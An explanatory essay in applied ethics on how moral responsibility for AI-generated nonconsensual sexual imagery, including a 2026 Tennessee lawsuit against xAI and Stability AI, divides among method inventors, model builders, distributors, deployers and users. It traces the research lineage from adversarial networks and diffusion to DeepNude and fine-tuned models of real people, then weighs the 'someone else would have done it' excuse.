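# Apportioning Moral Responsibility among Inventors of Machine-Learning Methods, Model Builders and Deployers

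## Who is in the chain, and what does it mean to hold them responsible?

Moral responsibility for machine-learning systems, a subject in applied ethics, concerns who should answer, and how, when someone uses a trained model to harm another person. A single harmful output usually depends on many people who never met: researchers who published a technique, a company that trained a model with it, others who passed the model on or built an app around it, and the person who typed the request. Nonconsensual intimate imagery is one of the clearest examples. The term covers sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, including synthetic images that a model generates from an ordinary photograph.

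### A case from Tennessee

In December 2025 a stranger messaged a young woman in Tennessee on Instagram to say that someone she knew had put sexual pictures of her on the chat platform Discord. The pictures were synthetic but made from real photographs, including one from her school's homecoming and one from her yearbook. The person who made them was a friend who had won her trust. This account comes from Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed in March for her and two other girls, so it contains allegations, not findings. According to Fortune (2026), the friend's Discord folder held images of at least 18 other girls, two of whom are now her co-plaintiffs. He had also traded files on Telegram and Mega for sexual images of other minors. Police arrested him in late December.

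He had used an app on his phone, and the plaintiffs have added to their account of which models it used. In March, citing law enforcement, they named Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). In July they added Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generator, alleging that the app relied on the company's tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Both allegations may be true, because an app can use more than one model. But half a year after the arrest, lawyers with information from the police were still revising the list of contributors.

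That list begins with the man himself and the unnamed company behind the app, followed by xAI, Stability AI or both. It also includes Discord, Telegram and Mega, which carried the files, and the strangers who bartered for them. Further back, it includes the people who assembled the training images. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* notes that a 2023 Stanford study found child sexual abuse material in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. The list ends with the researchers who worked out diffusion, the technique by which such a model refines random visual noise, step by step, into a picture.

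Even this leaves people out. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, mapped the technologies behind synthetic intimate images into 11 categories, including app stores, search engines and payment processors. They also found that several US states have made it a crime to create such images but have not clearly defined who in the supply chain counts as a "creator".

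### Five roles

Five roles cover the people who make the technology available or use it:

- A method inventor devises and publishes a general technique, such as a way of training image generators, without necessarily building a product.
- A model builder trains a particular model, and chooses its data, its safeguards and the manner of its release.
- A distributor hosts, adapts or passes on models that others made.
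- A deployer offers a model to the public as a service or product.
- A user operates the deployed model and, in cases like the Tennessee one, makes the harmful image.

One party can fill several of these roles. xAI trained Grok and also offers it to the public, so it is both builder and deployer. Since January 2026 it has also sold other firms access to its image generator, and those firms are deployers too. Stability AI released its models with open weights, so anyone can download the numerical parameters, run the models at home and alter them. Many people have altered them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Ding and colleagues count tens of thousands of variants, fine-tuned from open models, that are designed for nonconsensual intimate imagery. Someone who posts such a variant online is a distributor.

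Discord, Telegram and Mega passed on images rather than models, so they are not distributors in this sense, though they considerably affected how far the harm spread. The Tennessee plaintiffs have sued xAI and Stability AI but no method inventors.

### Senses of "responsible"

People who argue about who is responsible for such images often mean different things by "responsible". In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses: causal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Remedial responsibility, the duty to help put a harm right, should be added as a fifth.

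Causal responsibility is the weakest kind. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The homecoming photograph, the model, the app and the man's request were together sufficient to produce an image. Without the model, the rest would not have been sufficient, so whoever trained the model is a cause. Whoever took the photograph is also a cause, though nobody would blame the photographer. The test determines only whether someone was a cause, not how much they contributed.

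To be blameworthy, a person must also be a fitting target of resentment and punishment for what they did, as the man who requested the images is. Porter and colleagues distinguish attributability from accountability, which helps in judging the companies. An outcome is attributable to people if they brought it about voluntarily and could have foreseen it, and others may then reasonably ask them for their reasons. They are accountable, and deserve blame, only if they also failed in a duty or in the care that people owe one another. Stability AI may therefore have to explain its choice of safeguards even if its explanation is a good one.

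A party is liable when others may properly make it bear a cost, whether or not it is to blame. In the March complaint, for example, the plaintiffs accuse xAI of defective design under both negligence, which requires fault, and strict liability, which does not.

Remedial responsibility can fall on parties who did nothing wrong. A file-sharing site that unknowingly stored the girls' images ought to delete them once a victim reports them. Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, treat the duty to remedy as part of liability, but a party can have one without the other. Another plaintiff, a woman in Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at about age 11. He died two days after the authorities charged him, Michigan Public reported. There is little doubt that he is to blame, but he can neither compensate her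 nor help recover the files he traded.

The duties of a role bind whoever holds it before anyone comes to harm. US law, for example, requires companies like xAI to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Wyoming plaintiff alleges that xAI sent one report about her, left out the generated images and never supplied her stepfather's internet address, though officials asked for it repeatedly.

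The litigation shows how easily these senses of responsibility can be confused. Lieff Cabraser wrote in March that a generated image "could not have existed but for the model", then argued that xAI had produced abuse material and must pay for it. This argument moves from causation to liability, but on Porter and colleagues' account causation is necessary for both liability and blame and sufficient for neither. In July a lawyer for the plaintiffs accused Stability AI of dropping effective safeguards for profit. The company replied that it takes its "ethical responsibilities seriously" and has robust safeguards. Both could be right, because the lawyer was blaming the company for a particular decision and the company was describing how it performs its role in general.

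### When blame is fitting

Philosophers' lists of conditions for blame differ in detail but overlap heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Lima and Cha add wrongdoing and moral agency. If we assume that people and companies are moral agents, four conditions remain. A person or company must have helped to cause the outcome, had some control over it, known what might follow or been at fault for not knowing, and done something wrong.

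The clause about fault matters because ignorance is an excuse only when it is innocent, and what counts as innocent changes over time. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than expected. That surprise had some force as an excuse when worms were new, but it would have none today.

Applied to the five roles, the conditions raise doubts in different places.

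| Role | Condition most in doubt | Reason for the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| User | None | He chose the photographs, asked for the images and knew that the girls had not agreed |
| Deployer | Knowledge | An app maker may not know of a particular request, though one that advertises "undressing" can hardly plead ignorance |
| Distributor | Knowledge and control | A host can remove a model but cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded |
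| Model builder | Control (for open weights) and wrongdoing | Users can strip out safeguards, and people disagree about how much protection a builder owes |
| Method inventor | All four | The causal link is long, the inventor has no say in later uses, few uses are foreseeable in detail, and publishing research is ordinarily a good thing to do |

A model builder's responsibility depends largely on how much control it had at the time in question. The plaintiffs allege that every Grok image comes from xAI's own servers, even when the customer requests it through another firm's app. If so, xAI could have refused each request. Stability AI could not do this once its model's weights were public, but it had a great deal of control before release. In 2022 the company said it had filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and users protested. Michigan Public cites researchers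 at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere, who found that a more recent Stability AI model generated a higher proportion of sexual content than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it.

These findings are fair evidence that the builder could limit harmful output by filtering the training data, but weaker evidence about why the company's later models were more permissive. The plaintiffs' claim that the motive was profit remains an allegation. Filtering is also imperfect. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could generate child abuse material even after their makers had filtered the data. A builder of open weights therefore has only partial control over what a model can generate, and has nearly all of that control before release.

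### How this differs from the "responsibility gap"

Much philosophical writing on AI and responsibility starts from a different problem, which Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the less people can control or intervene in what a learning machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued similarly that if an autonomous weapon chose its own target and killed people unlawfully, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and pointless to blame the machine.

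Nobody intended the harm in those cases, or in many older computer accidents. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six patients because of software errors, poor testing and weak follow-up. The analysts who studied the accidents found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

The Tennessee case also involves many hands, but it has a culprit: the man who used the app and got what he asked for. The plaintiffs' lawyers stress that he did not control the individual steps of generation, but that does not excuse him, just as a libeller is not excused because the printing press placed the ink. So there is no responsibility gap at the user's end of the chain. It remains open how far responsibility extends back from him to the people who made his act possible.

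Porter and colleagues warn that the human nearest to an accident involving an autonomous system can absorb the blame for failures further up the chain. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. She was negligent but, unlike the man in Tennessee, did not want anyone hurt, so he is not a scapegoat in the way she was. The warning still applies to his case, because an obvious villain can draw attention away from companies upstream at least as well as a careless driver can.

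### Why the images wrong the person in them

How much anyone in the chain should do to prevent such images depends partly on how serious a wrong they are. The harms to the Tennessee girls are clear. According to the complaint, they suffer from anxiety, and two of them have trouble sleeping. One fears that college admissions officers will find the pictures and think they are real. The files circulated with the girls' first names and the name of their school. Whenever the images appear in a criminal case, the national clearinghouse will notify the girls, possibly for the rest of their lives. Because the girls were minors in the photographs, the images are also child sexual abuse material, which US law defines to include computer-made images of an identifiable child.

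An act may be wrong for reasons other than the harm it causes. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Carl Öhman. Someone uses pictures that a woman has posted online to make a pornographic deepfake of her. By stipulation, she can never find out and nobody else can ever see it, so her reputation, career and peace of mind are safe. Öhman thinks most people still feel that the maker has done something wrong, and an account based on harm alone has trouble explaining why.

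Öhman argues that deepfake pornography is wrong because it belongs to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this describes most actual cases but doubts that it identifies the basic wrong, since a deepfake of a rich and powerful man would seem to wrong him in the same way. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins appeal to a right that others not tamper with one's social identity. They developed this proposal for images that people share, so it fits a secret image less well. Kirkpatrick argues that each of us has an interest in deciding who may do what with our likeness. The maker of a deepfake overrides that authority and treats another person's identity as raw material.

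Kirkpatrick rejects the obvious reply that a secret deepfake is just a sexual fantasy made with better tools. A fantasy stays in the head, Kirkpatrick argues, whereas a deepfake uses a person's actual features to show her in acts she never agreed to. This description seems right, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that only harm matters, and Kirkpatrick concedes a stalemate on that point.

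The stalemate makes no difference to the Tennessee case, where the man shared the files widely, but it matters more for the duties of those upstream. If only sharing wronged people, the heaviest duties would fall on the platforms where images circulate, and a deployer could reasonably concentrate on keeping its outputs private. If making the image is already a wrong, a deployer contributes to a wrong each time its app fulfils such a request, and prompt removal afterwards repairs only part of the harm. The plaintiffs cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

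## How did image-generation research come to be used for nonconsensual sexual imagery?

Software for making nonconsensual sexual imagery grew out of two lines of research. The first began in 2014 with generative adversarial networks and led to DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The second began in 2015 with diffusion models, the basis of Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The early researchers in both lines did not set out to depict real people undressed, and others turned the work to that use only later.

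### From adversarial networks to DeepNude

In 2014 neural networks were already good at labelling pictures but poor at producing them. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) proposed training two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into an image, and a discriminator estimates whether a given image came from the generator or from the training data. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies, and both networks improve until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance.

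The group's stated aim was to avoid the often intractable probability calculations that earlier generative models needed, which it did by setting networks against each other. It tested the method on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs, published its code, and claimed only that the samples were competitive with those of the better existing models. It did not discuss misuse. More than two years later, the technique was still so limited that Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, had to use real photographs to illustrate what an ideal generator would produce.

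The next step was *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), in which a Berkeley group trained an adversarial network on pairs of pictures, such as the outline of a handbag and a photograph of the same handbag. The network could then convert new pictures of the first kind into the second. Until then researchers had mostly built a separate method for each such task, and the Berkeley group wanted one method for all of them. The method turned maps into aerial photographs, black-and-white pictures into colour and daytime scenes into night. For building facades, 400 pictures and under two hours of training on a single graphics card were enough to give decent results.

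The group released its code under the name pix2pix, and artists and hobbyists soon used it for their own projects, including turning line drawings into cats and sketches into portraits. The researchers added these projects to a later version of the paper to show how widely the method applied. They had good reason to advertise this generality, which the maker of DeepNude also needed.

An anonymous programmer who asked to go by "Alberto" told Vice that he had based his software, an app that undressed women in photos, on pix2pix (*This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*). He said he got the idea when he learned that adversarial networks could turn a daytime photo into a night-time one. He trained his own networks on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women, put the app online on 23 June 2019 and charged $50 for the full version. The app worked only on women, and when Vice's reporters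 tried a picture of a man, it gave him a vulva.

Alberto said he had started out of curiosity and turned the project into a product after failed start-ups and money trouble. He had also asked himself whether it could hurt someone. He reasoned that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, and that if he did not build it, someone else would within a year.

DeepNude's creator withdrew the app four days after launch. According to TechSpot's *Deepfake app that turned photos of women into nudes yanked* (2019), he explained that people were too likely to misuse it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against nonconsensual pornography, welcomed the withdrawal but objected that the abuse was the app's intended use, AFP (2019) reported. This seems right. People can misuse pix2pix because it has other uses,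 but it is hard to say what the proper use of DeepNude would have been. Critics told AFP that versions of the software were still available after the withdrawal.

### The face-swapping software of 2017

A shorter chain had already produced fake pornography of real women. Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department, says a Reddit forum for such videos opened on 2 November 2017. A Reddit user called "deepfakes", whose name became the general term, had used open-source machine-learning tools to put actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. The software learned a face from pictures and then stitched it into an existing video, which at first took hundreds of images and days of processing.

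In January 2018 a second user released an app that let people with less technical skill do the same thing. The Next Web (2018) reported that the app's maker had no connection with the first user and that the forum had 15,000 members. The forum had more than 91,000 members by the time Reddit banned it in February, according to Nextgov's *Google Gave the World Powerful AI Tools, and the World Made Porn* (2018). The app and the press coverage probably both contributed to that growth.

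The app's maker declined to condemn the technology, saying it had "many purposes, good and bad". Quinn and Colaner (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Value-Neutrality Thesis*, reply that nobody can call a technology neutral unless its potential benefits are at least comparable to its potential harms. They think face-swapping software fails this test and hold its makers morally responsible for the harm.

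Their test is crude, because the result depends on how broadly one describes the technology. The app ran on TensorFlow, a general machine-learning library that Google released for free in 2015. People also used TensorFlow to recognise images, look for signs of cancer and sort cucumbers, so it passes the test easily. Nextgov nevertheless traced the pornography to Google's release and complained that the company gave people who downloaded the library no guidance on ethical use. A library is neither a published method nor a trained model, but it is as general as a method, and this one made the app much easier to build.

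### From diffusion models to models of real people

The second line of research started with an idea from physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues wanted models flexible enough to capture complicated data but simple enough to calculate with. Their method gradually adds noise to the data, destroying its structure, and trains a model to reverse the process.

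Ho, Jain and Abbeel first showed that this method could produce good pictures five years later, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), using a simplified form of training. Their network takes an image with noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over 1,000 steps. Their model generated faces, churches and bedrooms, and it scored better than most earlier models of any kind on a standard collection of small images. Like Goodfellow's and Isola's groups, they published their code.

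Running so many steps on full-size images took a great deal of computing. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) instead compressed each image into a smaller representation, removed the noise there, and then expanded the result. In one comparison, this was at least 2.7 times as fast and gave better images. The researchers also trained a version that worked from written prompts. They hoped that reducing the computing needed would open the technology to more people, but acknowledged that it would also make manipulated images easier to produce. They wrote that "deep fakes" were already a common problem and that women were disproportionately affected. At least one group of method inventors therefore named this general kind of harm before the product that spread their method existed.

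Stability AI released that product, Stable Diffusion, with open weights in 2022. It was as general-purpose as the method. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, together had about 5 million downloads a month.

A generator of this kind can draw a dog, but it cannot draw a particular dog or a private person whose pictures it has never seen. Two further methods, both forms of fine-tuning, removed this limit.

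In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google, showed how to teach an image generator to depict a particular subject from three to five photographs. They fine-tuned the model to associate the subject with a rare word, which a user could then put into any prompt. If the subject was a dog, they also trained the model on its own pictures of ordinary dogs, so that it would not make every dog look like that one. The training took about five minutes on a high-end chip.

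DreamBooth's introduction gives the examples of a reader's dog travelling the world and a parrot starring in a storybook, and the paper tests the method on 30 subjects, all objects or pets. But applying the method to people was a small step. The paper likens it to a photo booth, and its survey of earlier work includes a technique for personalising a face generator, which needed around 100 pictures.

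The other method came from research on language. A large model stores what it has learned in big tables of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that keeps the tables fixed and trains a small correction to each, built from two thin strips of numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, two strips four numbers wide contain 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The stated purpose was to make it affordable to adapt models like OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for which the method cut the number of values to train by a factor of 10,000. The researchers tested it on language models, and others later applied it to image generators.

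With these methods, hobbyists could make and share models of named people. Hawkins and colleagues found reports from uploaders and in online tutorials that making one took about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. Users of "nudify" services don't have to make a model at all. Like DeepNude, these services turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one, but many now keep the model on a company's server. The app in the Tennessee case was of this general type.

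### The scale of the harm

The best measurements of the supply of such models come from Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford. They collected the public records of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on a popular site for sharing image models. Between November 2022 and December 2024, people uploaded 34,439 of these models and downloaded them 14.9 million times. About 80% used LoRA. Not all the subjects were famous; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

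The researchers then labelled by hand 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open model, on that site and on Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of these 2,080, 96% depicted women. The researchers attribute the overall rise mainly to cheap fine-tuning, which is plausible given how many of the models used LoRA. But uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released, so a better base model may also have contributed.

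The researchers counted models rather than images and generated no pictures. Someone can use a model of an actress for a harmless parody, and only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy". But the site's rules forbid sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to hide that a model is meant for them. The count also misses models that circulate privately, and one download can yield any number of pictures. The figure of 15 million downloads is therefore a poor measure of how many people have been abused. It does show that making models of real women, with no sign that they had agreed, was a common hobby by 2024.

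A few people uploaded a large share of the 34,439 models. The models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had posted 975 of them, and about half the accounts had posted only one each.

These counts omit nudify services, because the operators need not publish a model. But demand is clearly large. Hawkins and colleagues cite a report that a single deepfake pornography site received up to 17 million hits a month. They also cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. A whole school may hear about one picture, so neither figure measures the share of teenagers who were victims.

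The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). There was also a large shift from pictures to video. The foundation found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024, as The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported. It found 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of these fell into the gravest category in UK law, compared with 43% of videos not made with AI, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. If the two years' totals are comparable, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

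These totals count only what one charity's analysts found, and not every image shows a real child. But the videos often show real and recognisable victims, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

Reports from the children themselves are closer to the Tennessee case. In the first half of 2026, a British helpline received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked sexual imagery of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. By the end of June, 268 reports of confirmed abuse material had involved suspected fakes, according to ESCB, a British child-safeguarding board.

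### How far the papers are from the harm

The table counts the separate parties whose decisions came between a publication and a finished image, for DeepNude and for a shared model of a real woman. The count is one rough measure of the distance between the research and the imagery.

| Publication | Later decisions | General steps | Steps that served this use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial networks (2014) | 3 | pix2pix | DeepNude's maker; the user |
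| pix2pix (2016) | 2 | None | DeepNude's maker; the user |
| First diffusion paper (2015) | 6 | Ho and colleagues; latent diffusion; Stable Diffusion; the site that hosts the model | The person who fine-tunes the model; the user |
| Ho and colleagues (2020) | 5 | Latent diffusion; Stable Diffusion; the hosting site | The person who fine-tunes the model; the user |
| Latent diffusion (2021) | 4 | Stable Diffusion; the hosting site | The person who fine-tunes the model; the user |
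| LoRA (2021) | 4 | Its adaptation to image generators; the hosting site | The person who fine-tunes the model; the user |
| DreamBooth (2022) | 3 | The hosting site | The person who fine-tunes the model; the user |

The numbers depend on some debatable choices. The parties overlapped, since some of the researchers who devised latent diffusion also helped build Stable Diffusion. The person who fine-tunes a model of an actress may not intend sexual pictures, in which case only the user's step belongs in the last column. One person can also take several steps. Someone who fine-tunes a model and uses it at home needs no host, so only one person stands between DreamBooth and the harm. The face-swapper of 2017 also worked alone, using general tools to make pornography.

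Counting also treats all general steps alike, though some left much more work to be done than others. Someone who wanted a fake nude of a classmate would still have needed years of other people's research after the 2014 paper, but after DreamBooth and the release of Stable Diffusion he needed some photographs of her, a suitable computer and a little time.

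## Is an inventor responsible if someone else would have published the method anyway?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's image generators and chatbots, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), he told The New York Times that a part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have." Fortune (2023) combined this with a separate remark about how hard it is to stop "bad actors". In Metz's article the excuse follows the regret, so it seems to cover his whole career and not only misuse.

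The maker of DeepNude gave the same excuse in 2019, when he reasoned that someone else would build his app within a year. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. If the inventor had not published the method, someone else would have.
2. In that case the same harm would have happened anyway.
3. People are responsible for a harm only if it would not have happened without them.
4. So the inventor is not responsible for the harm.

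The claim that someone else would have published the method anyway may be false if nobody else was close to the same idea. Even if it is true, the inventor may still be responsible, because responsibility does not require making a difference to the outcome.

### Causes with a backup

The but-for test is a standard legal test of whether someone made a difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it, lawyers ask whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's action. The test is appealing because when people assign blame, they care whether the bad result would have happened anyway.

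The but-for test, under which an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it, fails when something else would have led to the same outcome. Suppose Ada publishes a method in March. Ben has the same result and plans to publish it in June, but he drops the project when he sees her paper. A company later trains a model with the method, and a man uses the model to make fake nudes of a classmate. If Ada had not published, Ben would have, and the man would still have made the pictures, so under the but-for test Ada did not cause them. Ben did not cause them either, because he published nothing. Under the test, then, neither inventor is a cause of the pictures, even though the pictures depended on the method.

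Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause acts first and stops another from operating. Courts readily hold the party who acted first liable, and not the other. No court would acquit a gunman because a second one was waiting to shoot the same victim.

An older essay with the same title, *Causation in the Law*, on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, discusses a related case in which both causes operate. Two hunters, acting independently, shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. Neither shot was necessary for the death, so by the but-for test neither hunter killed him. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a remedy in 1959, which Richard Wright later named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Porter and colleagues use this test for causal responsibility, under which an action is a cause if some set of conditions was enough for the result only with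 that action in it. Fumerton and Kress (2001) say in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars think Wright's version improves on Hart and Honoré's.

In Ada's case, the set contains her paper, the company's model, the photographs and the man's request. Together they were enough to produce the pictures, but they would not have been enough without her paper. Ben's draft could not replace it because he never published it. So Ada is a cause of the pictures, regardless of what Ben would have done.

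NESS may count too many people as causes. It makes someone who sells a gun to a killer a cause of the death even if the killer already had another gun, and Hart and Honoré were themselves reluctant to call the seller a cause. One could reply by describing the result more specifically, as a death from this particular gun. Ada's result could likewise be described as this particular picture, because Ben's version of the method might have produced a slightly different one. But this achieves little, since the girl in the picture has no reason to care whose equations produced it.

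The NESS test therefore shows that a replaceable inventor can still play a causal part. It does little to establish blame, because blameless people such as the homecoming photographer also pass it.

### How replaceable inventors are

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that in science, several people normally discover the same thing independently. He thought many discoveries look unique only because rivals stopped work when they saw the result in print. If he was right, many inventors had rivals who would have published the same result, and most of those rivals left no record of their work.

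The variational autoencoder is a clear example from machine learning. It is a network that learns to compress data into codes and to generate new data from such codes. Stable Diffusion uses one to shrink and expand its images. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted the idea in December 2013. Working independently, Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at the London laboratory DeepMind, posted essentially the same technique in January 2014. If either group had given up, the technique would still have appeared at most about a month later. Because both groups published, they resemble the two hunters more than Ada and Ben.

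Researchers took much longer to pursue other ideas. Anyone could have taken up the diffusion method in the five years between the first paper on it and the work of Ho and colleagues.

Hinton's own career also gives reason to doubt his excuse that someone else would have done the work. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he recalls that almost everyone in computer science dismissed neural networks as nonsense, and that the field's journals basically refused to publish work on them. He also says that he and Terry Sejnowski would not have arrived at their theory of Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, without talking to each other. Scientists who turn out to be right may exaggerate the opposition they faced, but his account still suggests that few others were ready to do the work in his place.

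The same difficulty arises in choosing a career. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours used the replaceability argument to show that the good someone does directly in a job can differ from the difference they make by taking it. It later warned, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), that inferring a low impact from replaceability requires a much more detailed analysis, and that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. Successful inventors presumably fit their work unusually well, so they may not be especially replaceable either.

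DeepNude's maker built on public code, so he was probably easier to replace than Hinton. The versions that circulated after he withdrew the app were copies of his program, so they do not show that someone else would have written it.

So a general method is likely to appear eventually if its ingredients are public and many people want what it does. None of this evidence gives a reliable estimate of how soon. *A Tech Blame Game* (Ware, 2018) adds that people can be too pessimistic about what is inevitable in technology. The claim that someone else would have published the method is incomplete without a date, because harm can happen before that other person would have published it.

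### What twelve months adds

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) measures the difference a worker makes by comparing her with her replacement. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. An inventor's replacement may do equally good work but do it later, so the difference the inventor makes is how much sooner the method appears.

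Suppose now that Ada publishes the method at the start of year 1, and that Ben would have published it at the start of year 2. The figures here are invented. Without safeguards, people use the method to make sexual images of 1,000 victims a year. Safeguards, which include filters in the models and laws against making the images, reduce that number to 200. Legitimate users save ten million hours of work a year. If Ada had kept quiet, safeguards would have arrived at the end of year 4, by which time there would have been 3,000 victims.

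| When safeguards arrive | Victims by the end of year 4 | Victims Ada's paper adds |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 4, as they would have anyway | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Six months earlier | 3,600 | 600 |
| Twelve months earlier | 3,200 | 200 |
| Fifteen months earlier | 3,000 | 0 |

If safeguards arrive on a fixed date, perhaps because a legislature sets its schedule without regard to the method, Ada adds a year of unprotected use. If people build safeguards only in response to abuse, and always take three years to do it, the safeguards also arrive a year early and she adds 200 victims. In general, if publication comes *a* years early and safeguards come *k* years early, she adds 1,000*a* − 800*k* victims. To cancel the added harm, safeguards would have to come early by more time than publication does. That could happen if Ada were more careful than Ben and released a detector for fake images along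 with her paper.

In every row she also adds ten million hours of saved work, as long as the safeguards do not hinder legitimate users. Arithmetic cannot settle whether that is worth 200 victims, or 1,000. But an inventor who argues that the harm would have come anyway has to accept that the benefits would have too, and can take credit for only one extra year of them.

The steady rates are unrealistic. If abuse grows with each year that a method is available, making everything happen a year earlier adds a year of abuse at the latest and highest rate. For example, the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos jumped between 2024 and 2025. If every step behind those videos had come a year later, the 2025 count might have been about as low as the 2024 count.

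Totals also hide harm to individuals. Even in the row that ends in zero, people used the method to abuse 1,000 victims in year 1, when it would not have existed without Ada's paper. Some of those victims might have suffered the same abuse later, and the earlier safeguards spare other people. But for any victim who would otherwise have escaped, Ada's paper passes even the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who merely accelerated a harm that was about to happen can sometimes plead in law that they chose the lesser evil, but a harm that is a year away is far from "about to happen".

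### Whether the excuse works

Suppose, though, that the replacement really would have done the same thing at once. In a 1975 essay later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover observes that if this justifies him, it is hard to find a wrong it would not justify, since even a hired killer could say that someone else would take the job.

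Glover nevertheless thinks that consequences should decide the matter, so he looks for ones the scientist has missed. If the scientist refused the job, he could do more useful research elsewhere, might slightly change his colleagues' view of weapons work, and could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover allows that taking the job may be right if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and has almost no chance of other work. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, concludes more generally that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. Side effects are larger for famous people, so the excuse that their choice makes no difference is weakest for them.

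In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has small children, needs work and opposes chemical warfare. If George turns down a weapons job, it will go to a man who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should take the job. Williams objects that this reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and the other chemist develops a weapon, the weapon is the outcome of that man's project, even though George could have slowed it down.

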